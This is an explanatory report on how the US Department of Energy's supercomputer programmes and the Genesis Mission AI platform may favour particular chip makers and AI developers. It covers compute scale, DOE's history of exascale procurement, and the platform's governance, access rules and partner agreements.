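# Government computing platforms for AI research and their effect on which firms lead

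## Why computing power matters and how a government platform could favour some firms

A government computing platform for AI research is a system of publicly funded computers, usually linked to scientific data and software, that a government opens to chosen researchers and companies. Governments have run supercomputers for science for decades, but more AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies now take part as suppliers, donors and users. The largest such platform belongs to the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for science that the US Department of Energy (DOE) has led since November 2025. Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, use the broader term "public compute" for any scheme that spends government money to give particular groups access to computing. These schemes may supply the chips themselves or vouchers for private cloud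 services.

The think tank CNAS tracks government-backed AI projects around the world. Its paper *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 59% of them as infrastructure, meaning data centres, supercomputers and access programmes. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

A government computing platform can help one company more than another, even if nobody intends it to. Whether that help changes which companies lead in AI depends first on how much computing power the leaders need and how much a government can offer.

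### Compute and the training of frontier models

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is usually counted in chips or chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Developers train and run most large models on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed.

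A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters and twenty trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

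Developers spend on this scale because it has produced better models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because each dollar now buys more chip performance.

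The final training run accounts for only a small part of an AI company's spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Companies also need compute for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. A company that received enough public compute for one frontier training run would still need many times that amount to remain competitive.

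### National laboratories and allocations

DOE owns 17 national laboratories, and AIP's *DOE National Laboratories* notes that contractors operate most of them. Some, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Most are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category that Gallo (2026) describes for Congress in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. These centres rely on federal money and do research that neither the government nor private firms could do as well alone. The relationship can last for decades. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

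These centres may see more sensitive government data and proprietary supplier data than an ordinary contractor does. In return, federal rules require them to act independently, be free of organisational conflicts of interest, and not use their access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The ban on competing does not apply to the parent organisation that runs a centre.

Scientists get time on a laboratory's supercomputer by applying for an allocation, a grant of machine time. DOE's main allocation programme, INCITE, awards 60% of the available time on the large machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026), INCITE received 143 proposals for 2026 and accepted 75, after four months of review by panels of outside scientists and a check of each project's technical readiness. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing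 Challenge, awards a further 10% to 30% of the time on each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The laboratories also accept requests year-round for smaller amounts of time, which applicants often use to test their code before submitting a full proposal.

Companies may apply too. The call for the next round, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027* (2026), is open to academia, government laboratories and industry. Among the 2026 winners are Qubit Pharmaceuticals, with 1.3 million node-hours on Argonne's Aurora, and the fusion company Type One Energy, with 1.1 million on Oak Ridge's Frontier. (A node is one of the thousands of separate computers that make up the machine.)

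Frontier has roughly 9,400 nodes, so Type One Energy's grant comes to about five days of the whole machine. That is generous for a fusion simulation but would be almost nothing for a leading AI developer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training reaches 40% of a machine's peak speed. At that rate, five days on Frontier would yield about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 0.5% of the number used to train Grok 4.

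### The gap between public and private computing

In 2019 governments and universities still owned most of the large computers suited to AI. Pilz and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the private share of their total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Machines of mixed ownership made up the rest. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company machines. By March 2025 El Capitan, a DOE machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis.

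Differences in spending explain much of this. Colossus had an estimated $7 billion of hardware, while El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government projects, cost about $600 million each. Governments also build a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve its millions of users.

The dataset captures only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It probably covers government machines better than private ones, since governments publish more about their projects. If so, the real public share is even smaller than the dataset shows.

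Epoch AI's 2026 figures measure ownership differently, by tracking who acquires the chips, but they support the same conclusion. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of that. Twenty months earlier, it had 22% of the capacity of what was then the largest private site.

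The table below compares El Capitan with the compute that five frontier developers used in December 2025. The developers' figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the ranges are wide because most of these companies disclose little.

| Machine or developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (public) | about 44,000 | |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
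| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |

Public computing looks stronger in the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that DOE machines took second, third and fourth place in November 2026, behind a Chinese system. But owners enter the ranking voluntarily, and cloud companies have little reason to tie up a valuable machine for the test. The test also uses high-precision arithmetic that AI training mostly does without. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low number to AI data centres absorbing the new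 hardware.

A government or university can rent computing power from a cloud company instead of owning a computer, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short period, can cost more than academic researchers can pay. This is one of the main arguments for public platforms. It also suggests that, among businesses, the platforms' computing time could matter most to young or specialised companies rather than the five in the table. A platform would need to be far larger than any machine DOE had in early 2025 to change the order of those five by lending them computing time.

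### Six routes of influence

A public platform provides more than computing time. It can help one firm more than another in six distinct ways, referred to here as routes of influence.

A government computing platform may benefit the firms that supply its hardware. AMD, a rival of Nvidia in GPUs, is developing two machines in a $1 billion deal with DOE, and the first, Lux, entered the TOP500 in fourteenth place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Besides the sale, AMD may gain from lock-in, the cost of changing supplier once software, skills and data fit one supplier's product. Scientists who have rewritten their programs for AMD's chips have a reason to want them again.

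Companies may also share a public machine's capacity. If a cloud company pays half the cost of a computer at a national laboratory and takes half the chip-hours, it gains a site and a power supply that its rivals must find elsewhere. This is an advantage because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page that the Department of Energy (DOE) has since updated, describes related plans for partnerships with private developers to put AI data centres on DOE land.

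A government platform could also favour the firms whose models researchers learn to use. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in-kind contributions of AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Companies and other organisations take part in the Genesis Mission through this membership body. A chemist who spends two years building laboratory software around one company's free model will probably pay to keep using that model when the credits run out.

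Data may be worth more than chips to a company that already has plenty of chips. A laboratory might hold thirty years of unpublished measurements of how alloys fail under radiation, and a developer that trained on them would have a model that competitors could not reproduce with data from the open internet. The company's contract with the laboratory also has to settle who owns the results. The conflict-of-interest rules Gallo describes apply to the laboratory, so a partner company's duties depend largely on that contract.

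The government's choice of problems favours firms with the relevant capabilities. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists national challenges under themes such as energy, nuclear science and health, and reports a $215 million effort to make quantum computers useful to science by 2028. This money helps the few companies that build quantum computers but does very little for a company whose strength is customer-service chatbots.

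Finally, a platform could favour some firms through its managers' decisions about who may join, on grounds that may include security, nationality or willingness to accept the government's terms. If they turn away a small AI company, it loses access to the platform's data and users, and it may also lose some private customers who take the refusal as a warning.

The routes often overlap. Under a single agreement, a company can sell its chips, reserve some of the capacity for its own use and get its engineers access to the laboratory's data. That makes it hard to tell afterwards which part of the agreement helped the company.

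### What "leading" can mean

A company can lead in the capability of its models, in revenue, in market share or in the computing power it owns, and different companies often lead on different measures. Epoch AI publishes an index of capability that combines many tests into one scale. Google owns by far the most computing power, with around a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Google rents much of this capacity to customers and uses some of the rest for purposes such as recommending content. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, may have had less computing power than OpenAI, which rents nearly all of what it uses. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in models that write software on their own.

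Firms can also rank differently on other pairs of measures. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole of its first Colossus data centre, a leading machine, to its competitor Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Epoch AI describes open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. Among chip makers, AMD accounted for over 40% of the TOP500 in November 2026, a list on which government machines hold many of the top places, but Nvidia makes the majority of the world's AI chips.

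Whether a government platform helped a company lead depends on the measure, so anyone who claims it did needs to specify which one. A chip order can raise AMD's revenue and share of the supercomputer market without improving any AI model. Access to rare scientific data could improve a developer's chemistry models without increasing its revenue.

### Telling help from selection

Suppose a government picks a chip maker for its platform, and the chip maker's sales double over the next three years. The contract may have helped, but the sales might well have doubled without it. Officials tend to pick companies that already lead, because those companies have good products and can deliver. This selection problem affects almost every case of public support for AI firms.

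It is especially hard to tell whether a government platform helped an AI firm take the lead, because a lead in AI tends to grow by itself. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, better infrastructure produces more capable models, and more capable models attract users and further investment. Private demand can produce enormous growth without government help. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI points to demand for models that write code and carry out tasks, but someone who considered only the timing could credit the Genesis Mission, which had begun a few months earlier and to which Anthropic later contributed.

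The way a government chooses firms can hide a contract's effect as well as make it look as if there was one when there wasn't. For example, a government that wants a second source of chips may deliberately choose a company that trails its competitors. If the company still trails five years later, the contract may seem to have had no effect, even though it may have kept the company in business.

Without a controlled experiment, three tests can narrow the possibilities. One is timing, which requires the gain to come after the support, by an interval that fits the way the support is thought to have helped. A machine that started work in late 2026 cannot have trained a model released in 2025. The interval should be measured from the announcement, since investors and customers may react to a government contract long before the first chip arrives. If the company was already growing at the same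 rate before then, the timing is only weak evidence that the support helped.

The second test is the size of the public support relative to the firm's own resources. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, about sixteen times the cost of Frontier's hardware. Public computing worth $100 million would have covered roughly one day of that spending, but it could support a small company for years. This test works well for chips and machine time, which have a price. It works badly for restricted data or a government's endorsement, which may be worth far more than anyone paid for them.

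The third test is to compare the company that won the contract with similar rivals that did not. If the rivals grew just as fast, the contract probably made little difference. INCITE comes close to allowing this comparison, because companies whose proposals narrowly failed should resemble those whose proposals narrowly passed. The comparison is much harder among frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contribute to the Genesis Consortium, which leaves very few companies of their size outside it.

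## Earlier federal supercomputers and the chip makers that supplied them

DOE has bought supercomputers from private companies for decades. It ordered five large machines between 2014 and 2019, long enough ago to see what happened to the suppliers. Nvidia supplied the GPUs for Summit and Sierra, Intel supplied the processors for Aurora, and AMD supplied those for Frontier and El Capitan. DOE also gave all three companies research money, but they have fared very differently in AI since.

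### How DOE bought a supercomputer

In 2011 DOE wanted a machine that could do a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second, a speed called exascale, by about 2020. No company at the time sold a computer close to that fast. DOE also wanted the machine to draw no more than 20 megawatts, and it doubted that commercial demand would produce the technology in time, as the AMD engineers Loh, Schulte and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey*.

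DOE therefore paid companies for research years before it ordered the machine. It put $62.4 million into the first programme, FastForward, which began in 2012, according to The Next Platform's *AMD's Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024). Berkeley Lab's *$25.4 Million for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013) describes the next, DesignForward, which paid AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel and Nvidia to work on how the machine's parts would communicate. The Department of Energy (2014) then announced about $100 million for a second FastForward round with the same five companies. According to Argonne National Laboratory, a second DesignForward round added $10 million but did not include Nvidia.

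In June 2017, under PathForward, the largest of the five programmes, the Department of Energy (DOE, 2017) awarded $258 million over three years to six companies: AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia. Each company had to pay at least 40% of its project's total cost, bringing the total investment to at least $430 million. DOE's own spending on the five programmes came to about $456 million, less than the price of one exascale machine.

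*CORAL Acquisition Update* (Bland, 2014) describes how Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore bought their machines together through a competition. Livermore issued one call for proposals for all three laboratories. A joint team picked the two proposals that offered the government the best value, giving the most weight to predicted speed on real scientific programs. Each winner was to get a research contract to finish its design, and each laboratory negotiated its own contract for a computer. The laboratories and the suppliers then worked on the design together for several years.

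DOE often ordered chips that did not yet exist. AMD (2019), for example, announced that Frontier would use future generations of its processors. To limit the risk, the laboratories listed "diversity" among their criteria, and Oak Ridge and Argonne had to choose different architectures. The rule also kept any single design from winning every order.

The government owned the finished machine, and scientists applied for time on it. Suppliers got money, engineering experience and a well-known customer, but no share of the machine's capacity.

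### Five machines and their delays

DOE announced $325 million for Summit and Sierra in November 2014. IBM led the project and supplied the CPUs, the general-purpose processors that handle work poorly suited to GPUs. Nvidia supplied the GPUs and Mellanox the network. Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, already used Nvidia GPUs, with one GPU and one AMD CPU in each of its 18,688 nodes. Summit's design called for far fewer but more powerful nodes, each with several GPUs connected by Nvidia's NVLink at five to twelve times the speed of the standard link.

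Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore signs contract with IBM* (2014) gave 2017 as the delivery date for Sierra, and Oak Ridge expected Summit in the same year. Oak Ridge unveiled Summit in June 2018. It had a peak speed of 200 petaflops, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Launches America's New Top Supercomputer for Science* (2018).

Argonne had to choose something different and went with Intel. The project that became Aurora was announced in 2015, according to *Racing Against China, U.S. Reveals Details of $500 Million Supercomputer*, which the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility republished. By March 2019, Intel and DOE had reworked it into a contract worth over $500 million for what the Department of Energy (2019) called the first US exascale machine, with Cray as the subcontractor. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's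 *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer* gave 2021 as the delivery date. Researchers did not get access until 28 January 2025, the date of Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). Intel's 2021 results included a one-time charge at its federal business. In *Intel Reports Q4 2021 and FY 2021 Earnings*, AnandTech interpreted the charge as a penalty for not finishing Aurora on time.

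The Department of Energy (2019) announced a contract with Cray for the Frontier supercomputer worth over $600 million, including about $100 million for research and development, according to AnandTech's *US Dept of Energy Announces Frontier Supercomputer*. HPE bought Cray later that year. In May 2022, HPE (2022) announced that Frontier had become the world's first exascale supercomputer, with 9,408 AMD CPUs and four AMD GPUs per CPU.

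Livermore's El Capitan, which mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme, followed under a $600 million contract with Cray. The Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) gave late 2022 as the expected delivery date. In November 2024 El Capitan became the world's fastest computer, at 1.742 exaflops, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* (2024). The laboratory dedicated it in January 2025, as Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reported.

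| Machine | Main chip suppliers | Contract value | Planned delivery | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | IBM, Nvidia | $325 million with Sierra | 2017 | Unveiled June 2018 |
| Sierra | IBM, Nvidia | $325 million with Summit | 2017 | In service 2018 |
| Frontier | AMD | over $600 million | 2021 | Exascale May 2022 |
| El Capitan | AMD | $600 million | late 2022 | World's fastest November 2024 |
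| Aurora | Intel | over $500 million | 2021 | Open to researchers January 2025 |

All five were late, Aurora by more than three years. Dividing the orders protected DOE as a whole, because it had Frontier while Intel was still working on Aurora, but Argonne's users had to wait.

### What AMD's AI chips owe to DOE

In 2012 AMD was pulling out of the market for data-centre CPUs and had no strong data-centre GPU, according to The Next Platform. The publication argues that DOE's research money gave AMD's engineers a chance to plan for the long term. AMD took part in all five research programmes. In the second FastForward round it won $32 million, almost a third of the total, according to a press release that Loh and colleagues cite.

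AMD proposed to put a CPU, a GPU and fast memory into a single package. In an ordinary computer the two processors have separate memories, so a program has to copy data to the GPU before a calculation and copy the results back. In AMD's design both would use the same memory, which would save time and electricity and make the machine easier to program. The engineers drew up four versions between 2012 and 2018 and dropped some ideas in the process, including memory chips that could do part of the calculation themselves.

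AMD did not build any of the four versions of the single-package design for Frontier, because the technology for stacking and connecting so much silicon was not ready. Frontier instead used separate CPUs and GPUs with a fast link between them. The single package finally reached production as the MI300A, the processor in El Capitan. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) traces the MI300A to the design AMD began under FastForward.

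The MI300A also led directly to a commercial AI chip, the MI300X. AMD makes the MI300A from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that fit together in one package. Six of them are for the GPU and three are for the CPU. To make the MI300X, a processor for large language models, AMD replaced the three CPU chiplets with two more GPU chiplets and added memory, so it did not have to design any new compute silicon.

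DOE's money also influenced AMD's wider product range. In the research programmes, AMD's engineers asked what a GPU would look like without graphics circuits. Loh and colleagues connect that work to CDNA, the line of data-centre GPUs that includes the chips in Frontier and El Capitan. The first CDNA product, the MI100 of 2020, was for high-precision scientific calculation, as Smith and Alla (2024) show in *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture*. The programmes also helped AMD expand ROCm, the software that lets programmers use its GPUs.

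Loh and colleagues, who were AMD employees, wrote that the company's exascale work "would not have happened without the strong public-private partnership". They were writing about an important customer, and their statement is about supercomputers, not AMD's AI business.

Their account also contains evidence that DOE mattered less. By 2011, before the first DOE grant, AMD had a consumer chip that combined a CPU and a GPU, and it was already developing GPUs with stacked memory. It turned to chiplets partly because the cost of advanced silicon was rising. It then changed the DOE design so that it could reuse chiplets from its ordinary server processors.

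By the time AMD was planning its second generation of exascale chips, which includes the MI300A, demand for machine-learning products strongly influenced the design, according to Smith and colleagues. The specifications support this. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit calculations, but each compute unit in the MI300A's GPU does no more of these per clock cycle than a unit in Frontier's GPUs. It does twice as many of the 16-bit matrix calculations that AI models use heavily, and AMD added an 8-bit format that is twice as fast again.

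### Whether federal orders changed the market

AMD is now a large AI supplier, though Nvidia still makes most of the world's AI chips. AMD's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, up 45% on a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Data-centre products brought in $8.5 billion of that, up 97% (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). AMD expects its total sales to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and Meta is testing early units of AMD's first complete AI server racks (박, 2026, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*).

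The order of events fits the claim that DOE helped AMD's technology. The research money started in 2012, the order for Frontier came in 2019, and the MI300 chips appeared in 2023. This timing is much weaker evidence that DOE caused the recent growth in sales, which came during a worldwide rush to buy AI hardware. AMD's data-centre sales figure also includes CPUs, and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that cloud companies had bought many of them to run AI agents.

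The contracts for Frontier and El Capitan were worth about $1.2 billion together, or about 13 days of AMD's data-centre sales in the third quarter of 2026. AMD received only part of that money, because Cray was the main contractor. But AMD was much smaller when it won the contracts, and it is fairer to judge them against its size then. A $32 million research award was worth far more to AMD when it was retreating from data centres than it would be today.

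The other suppliers' records weaken the case that DOE decided which firms would lead. Intel had research funding and a contract almost as large as Frontier's, but it delivered Aurora years late. IBM won Summit and Sierra and took part in PathForward, but none of the three exascale machines uses its processors. None of them uses Nvidia's processors either, yet Nvidia came to dominate AI chips.

Nvidia, however, also succeeded with DOE support. The department had bought its GPUs for Titan and Summit and paid it for research. Because DOE supported all the main American candidates, there is no similar company without DOE money to show how AMD would have done on its own.

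The Next Platform argues that DOE kept a second supplier in the market, and describes AMD as something of a counterweight to Nvidia. On this view, DOE paid AMD to develop large GPUs when few private customers wanted them, then placed orders big enough to force the company to make them work. A second supplier can benefit every buyer, even if it never overtakes the first, because buyers can use it to bargain over prices and can buy from it in a shortage.

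The Frontier order also made it easier for scientists to leave Nvidia. DOE researchers were writing exascale programs on Summit, which used Nvidia GPUs, and then had to run them on AMD GPUs. Cray and AMD agreed to improve the programming tools as part of the project. AMD's ROCm software includes HIP, which closely resembles Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, and helps programmers convert CUDA code. Many DOE teams also used software layers such as Kokkos and RAJA, which let the same program run on different makers' chips.

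However, AMD's need to imitate CUDA shows how strong Nvidia's position in software already was. Lock-in gave AI companies a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. DOE's work helped less with this problem because it focused on languages and tools for scientific computing. That focus was partly deliberate, as Loh and colleagues recall that DOE wanted to avoid paying for technology that mainly benefited other markets.

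Private buyers also had far more money to spend. Purchases by the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute affected a chip maker's sales much more than two or three government machines did. Their demand turned AMD's supercomputer designs into a large AI business.

DOE probably helped AMD have a competitive AI chip ready in 2023, when customers were looking for an alternative to Nvidia. AMD might have managed this alone, since it was already working on several of the main ideas, but it would probably have taken longer. The evidence that federal orders determined which firm leads the market is very weak. DOE still divides its business, with Nvidia GPUs in Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox machines and AMD GPUs in Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge. Intel, which built Aurora, supplies GPUs for none of the four.

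## The Genesis Mission order and its shared platform

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot provide new money by itself. DOE's earlier supercomputers gave scientists machine time. The order tells DOE to connect such machines with laboratory data, AI models and automated experiments, and to bring in private companies as partners. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes in detail who runs this system but is vague about how companies may profit from it.

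### Who sets the priorities

The Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, holds most of the power under the order. He sets priorities within DOE, runs the Platform and decides how outside partners may take part. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", which mainly means issuing guidance and coordinating the other federal agencies. The order lets the Secretary appoint a senior official to manage the mission day to day. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

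The Secretary and the science adviser share control over which problems the mission works on. The Secretary lists at least 20 national challenges in fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The science adviser reviews the list and adds proposals from other agencies. Agencies in the mission must then use the Platform for research on the challenges in the final list, as far as their budgets and legal duties allow.

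The Secretary has to coordinate with the science adviser and the president's special adviser for AI and crypto on partnerships with companies. No competition regulator or independent board has a formal role. Congress still controls the budget, which gives it a strong check on the whole programme. But the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that DOE turned away would have to sue under some other law.

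### What the Platform must contain, and by when

The order lists six kinds of resource for the Platform:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI software, including agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own)
- simulation and design tools
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks
- scientific datasets, including private ones
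- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the intended result a "closed-loop" system. A model might propose a new alloy, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the results would go back to the model to help it choose the next alloy. Such a loop could run day and night, with scientists checking the results and changing the goals.

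The order set these deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025:

| Time allowed | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Secretary submits a list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Secretary identifies available computing, storage and networks, including those of industry partners |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Secretary identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add more data |
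| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Secretary seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Secretary sends the first annual report to the president |

The science adviser had 30 days to review the list of challenges after receiving it, or until 22 February if the Secretary submitted the list on the last day allowed.

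The order does not require DOE to publish any of this work, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met every deadline. The 270-day task required the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" the Platform, and only if funding was available.

### What DOE has built

DOE announced 26 challenges in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Genesis Mission*. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that they include a digital platform for fusion research and ways to manage new data centres' energy use. Another challenge is digitising old nuclear records.

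The mission spread well beyond DOE in July. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) named more than 15 participating agencies and set out 18 challenges, many of which combine several agencies' data. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, plans to use health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program to train models that detect disease early. NASA is contributing more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The rules on who may use the Platform's data therefore matter to drug companies and hospitals as well as energy firms.

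DOE is building much of the Platform through two projects, the American Science Cloud (AmSC) and the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon). Their legal basis is Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the July 2025 tax and spending law, which predates the Genesis order. The section provided $150 million for DOE to prepare laboratory data for AI and start building models with it. The AmSC team told prospective users in its *Webinar Q&A* that it had secured funding for one year.

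AmSC connects computers and data that remain at separate laboratories. A scientist signs in once, finds a dataset in a shared catalogue and sends a job to a supercomputer at Argonne, Berkeley or Oak Ridge. If they don't choose a machine, software is supposed to pick a suitable one. ModCon builds software that many science teams can reuse. Its own teams work on model evaluation, security, agents and models that improve themselves, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026).

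The *AmSC November Webinar Slides* list Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD among the American Science Cloud's (AmSC) industry collaborators and include an Industry Council in its leadership chart. DOE headquarters guides the project's priorities, so the council does not control AmSC, but its members could learn early what DOE needs and argue for technical choices that suit their products. On its website, AmSC also invites cloud companies to test their technology on DOE's hardest workloads and turn successful pilots into lasting services.

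DOE showed the Platform to the public on 22 July 2026, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, shown after several delays during the event, and that some of the audience felt let down. The video showed users choosing an AI model, generating a key and starting work without waiting for a purchase order. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, said the Platform "levels the playing field" for participating institutions. A small laboratory would have access to the same commercial models as a large one.

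### Who can use the Platform

Far fewer people can use the Platform than the video suggested. In May 2026, only DOE laboratory staff could log in to AmSC, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a talk for particle physicists. By September, DOE had opened it to teams that had a first-phase Genesis research award and DOE approval to use the Model Access Gateway, a service for using AI models. The American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* list no other way to get access. A company outside these teams cannot simply sign up, and joining the Genesis Mission Consortium does not seem to be enough.

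According to the American Science Cloud (AmSC) *Getting Started* guide, the leader of a winning team first completes a questionnaire about the resources the team needs. If DOE approves, the leader requests an account and asks AmSC to create a project. The other members then apply for their own accounts, and the leader decides whether to admit them. AmSC gives computing resources to the project rather than to individuals. Staff at several DOE laboratories can log in with their usual credentials, while employees of private companies have to apply for a separate AmSC account.

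The American Science Cloud (AmSC) mainly gives an approved team access to AI models. Through its Model Access Gateway, team members can chat with language models or call them from their own software, and AmSC deducts the usage from the project's allocation. The late October 2026 version of the *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page listed data discovery and agentic workflows as planned but not yet active.

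The Platform has therefore done more so far to give scientists access to companies' models than to give companies access to laboratory data. This gives the model suppliers an early chance to win users. Department of Energy guidance for the teams names three coding assistants as examples, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and advises beginners to start with just one. Beginners who follow this advice could become locked in to their first choice.

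DOE has taken some steps to prevent this. The same guidance recommends that teams write their project instructions in a format that works with any supplier's assistant, and a single gateway to many models makes switching easier. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that when 24 organisations signed agreements with DOE in December 2025, the department said any products for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic" (they should not depend on one company's hardware).

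### The rules for outside partners

Section 5(c) of the order requires DOE to set the terms on which companies take part. DOE must write standard agreements, settle who owns the results and who may sell them, protect trade secrets, set rules for access to data, and vet users. The section also requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit" but does not define the phrase.

DOE has made the most progress on standard agreements. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including AMD, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Cerebras, signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions and leave detailed rights to later contracts. In July 2026 DOE published much more detailed templates for its research awards, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). An "other transaction" is a legal agreement other than a purchase contract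 or grant, and it gives the two sides more freedom to negotiate. Any company that DOE selects for one of these awards must negotiate such an agreement, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

The partners in a project also sign an agreement among themselves. For work with a DOE laboratory, the department offers a template for a "bridge" agreement, which is needed because the laboratory already has its own contract with the government. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, for example, applies the laboratory's existing data rules to Genesis work, along with any rights in an approved bridge agreement. All these templates belong to a single funding call, so a company that works with a laboratory under another arrangement may get quite different terms.

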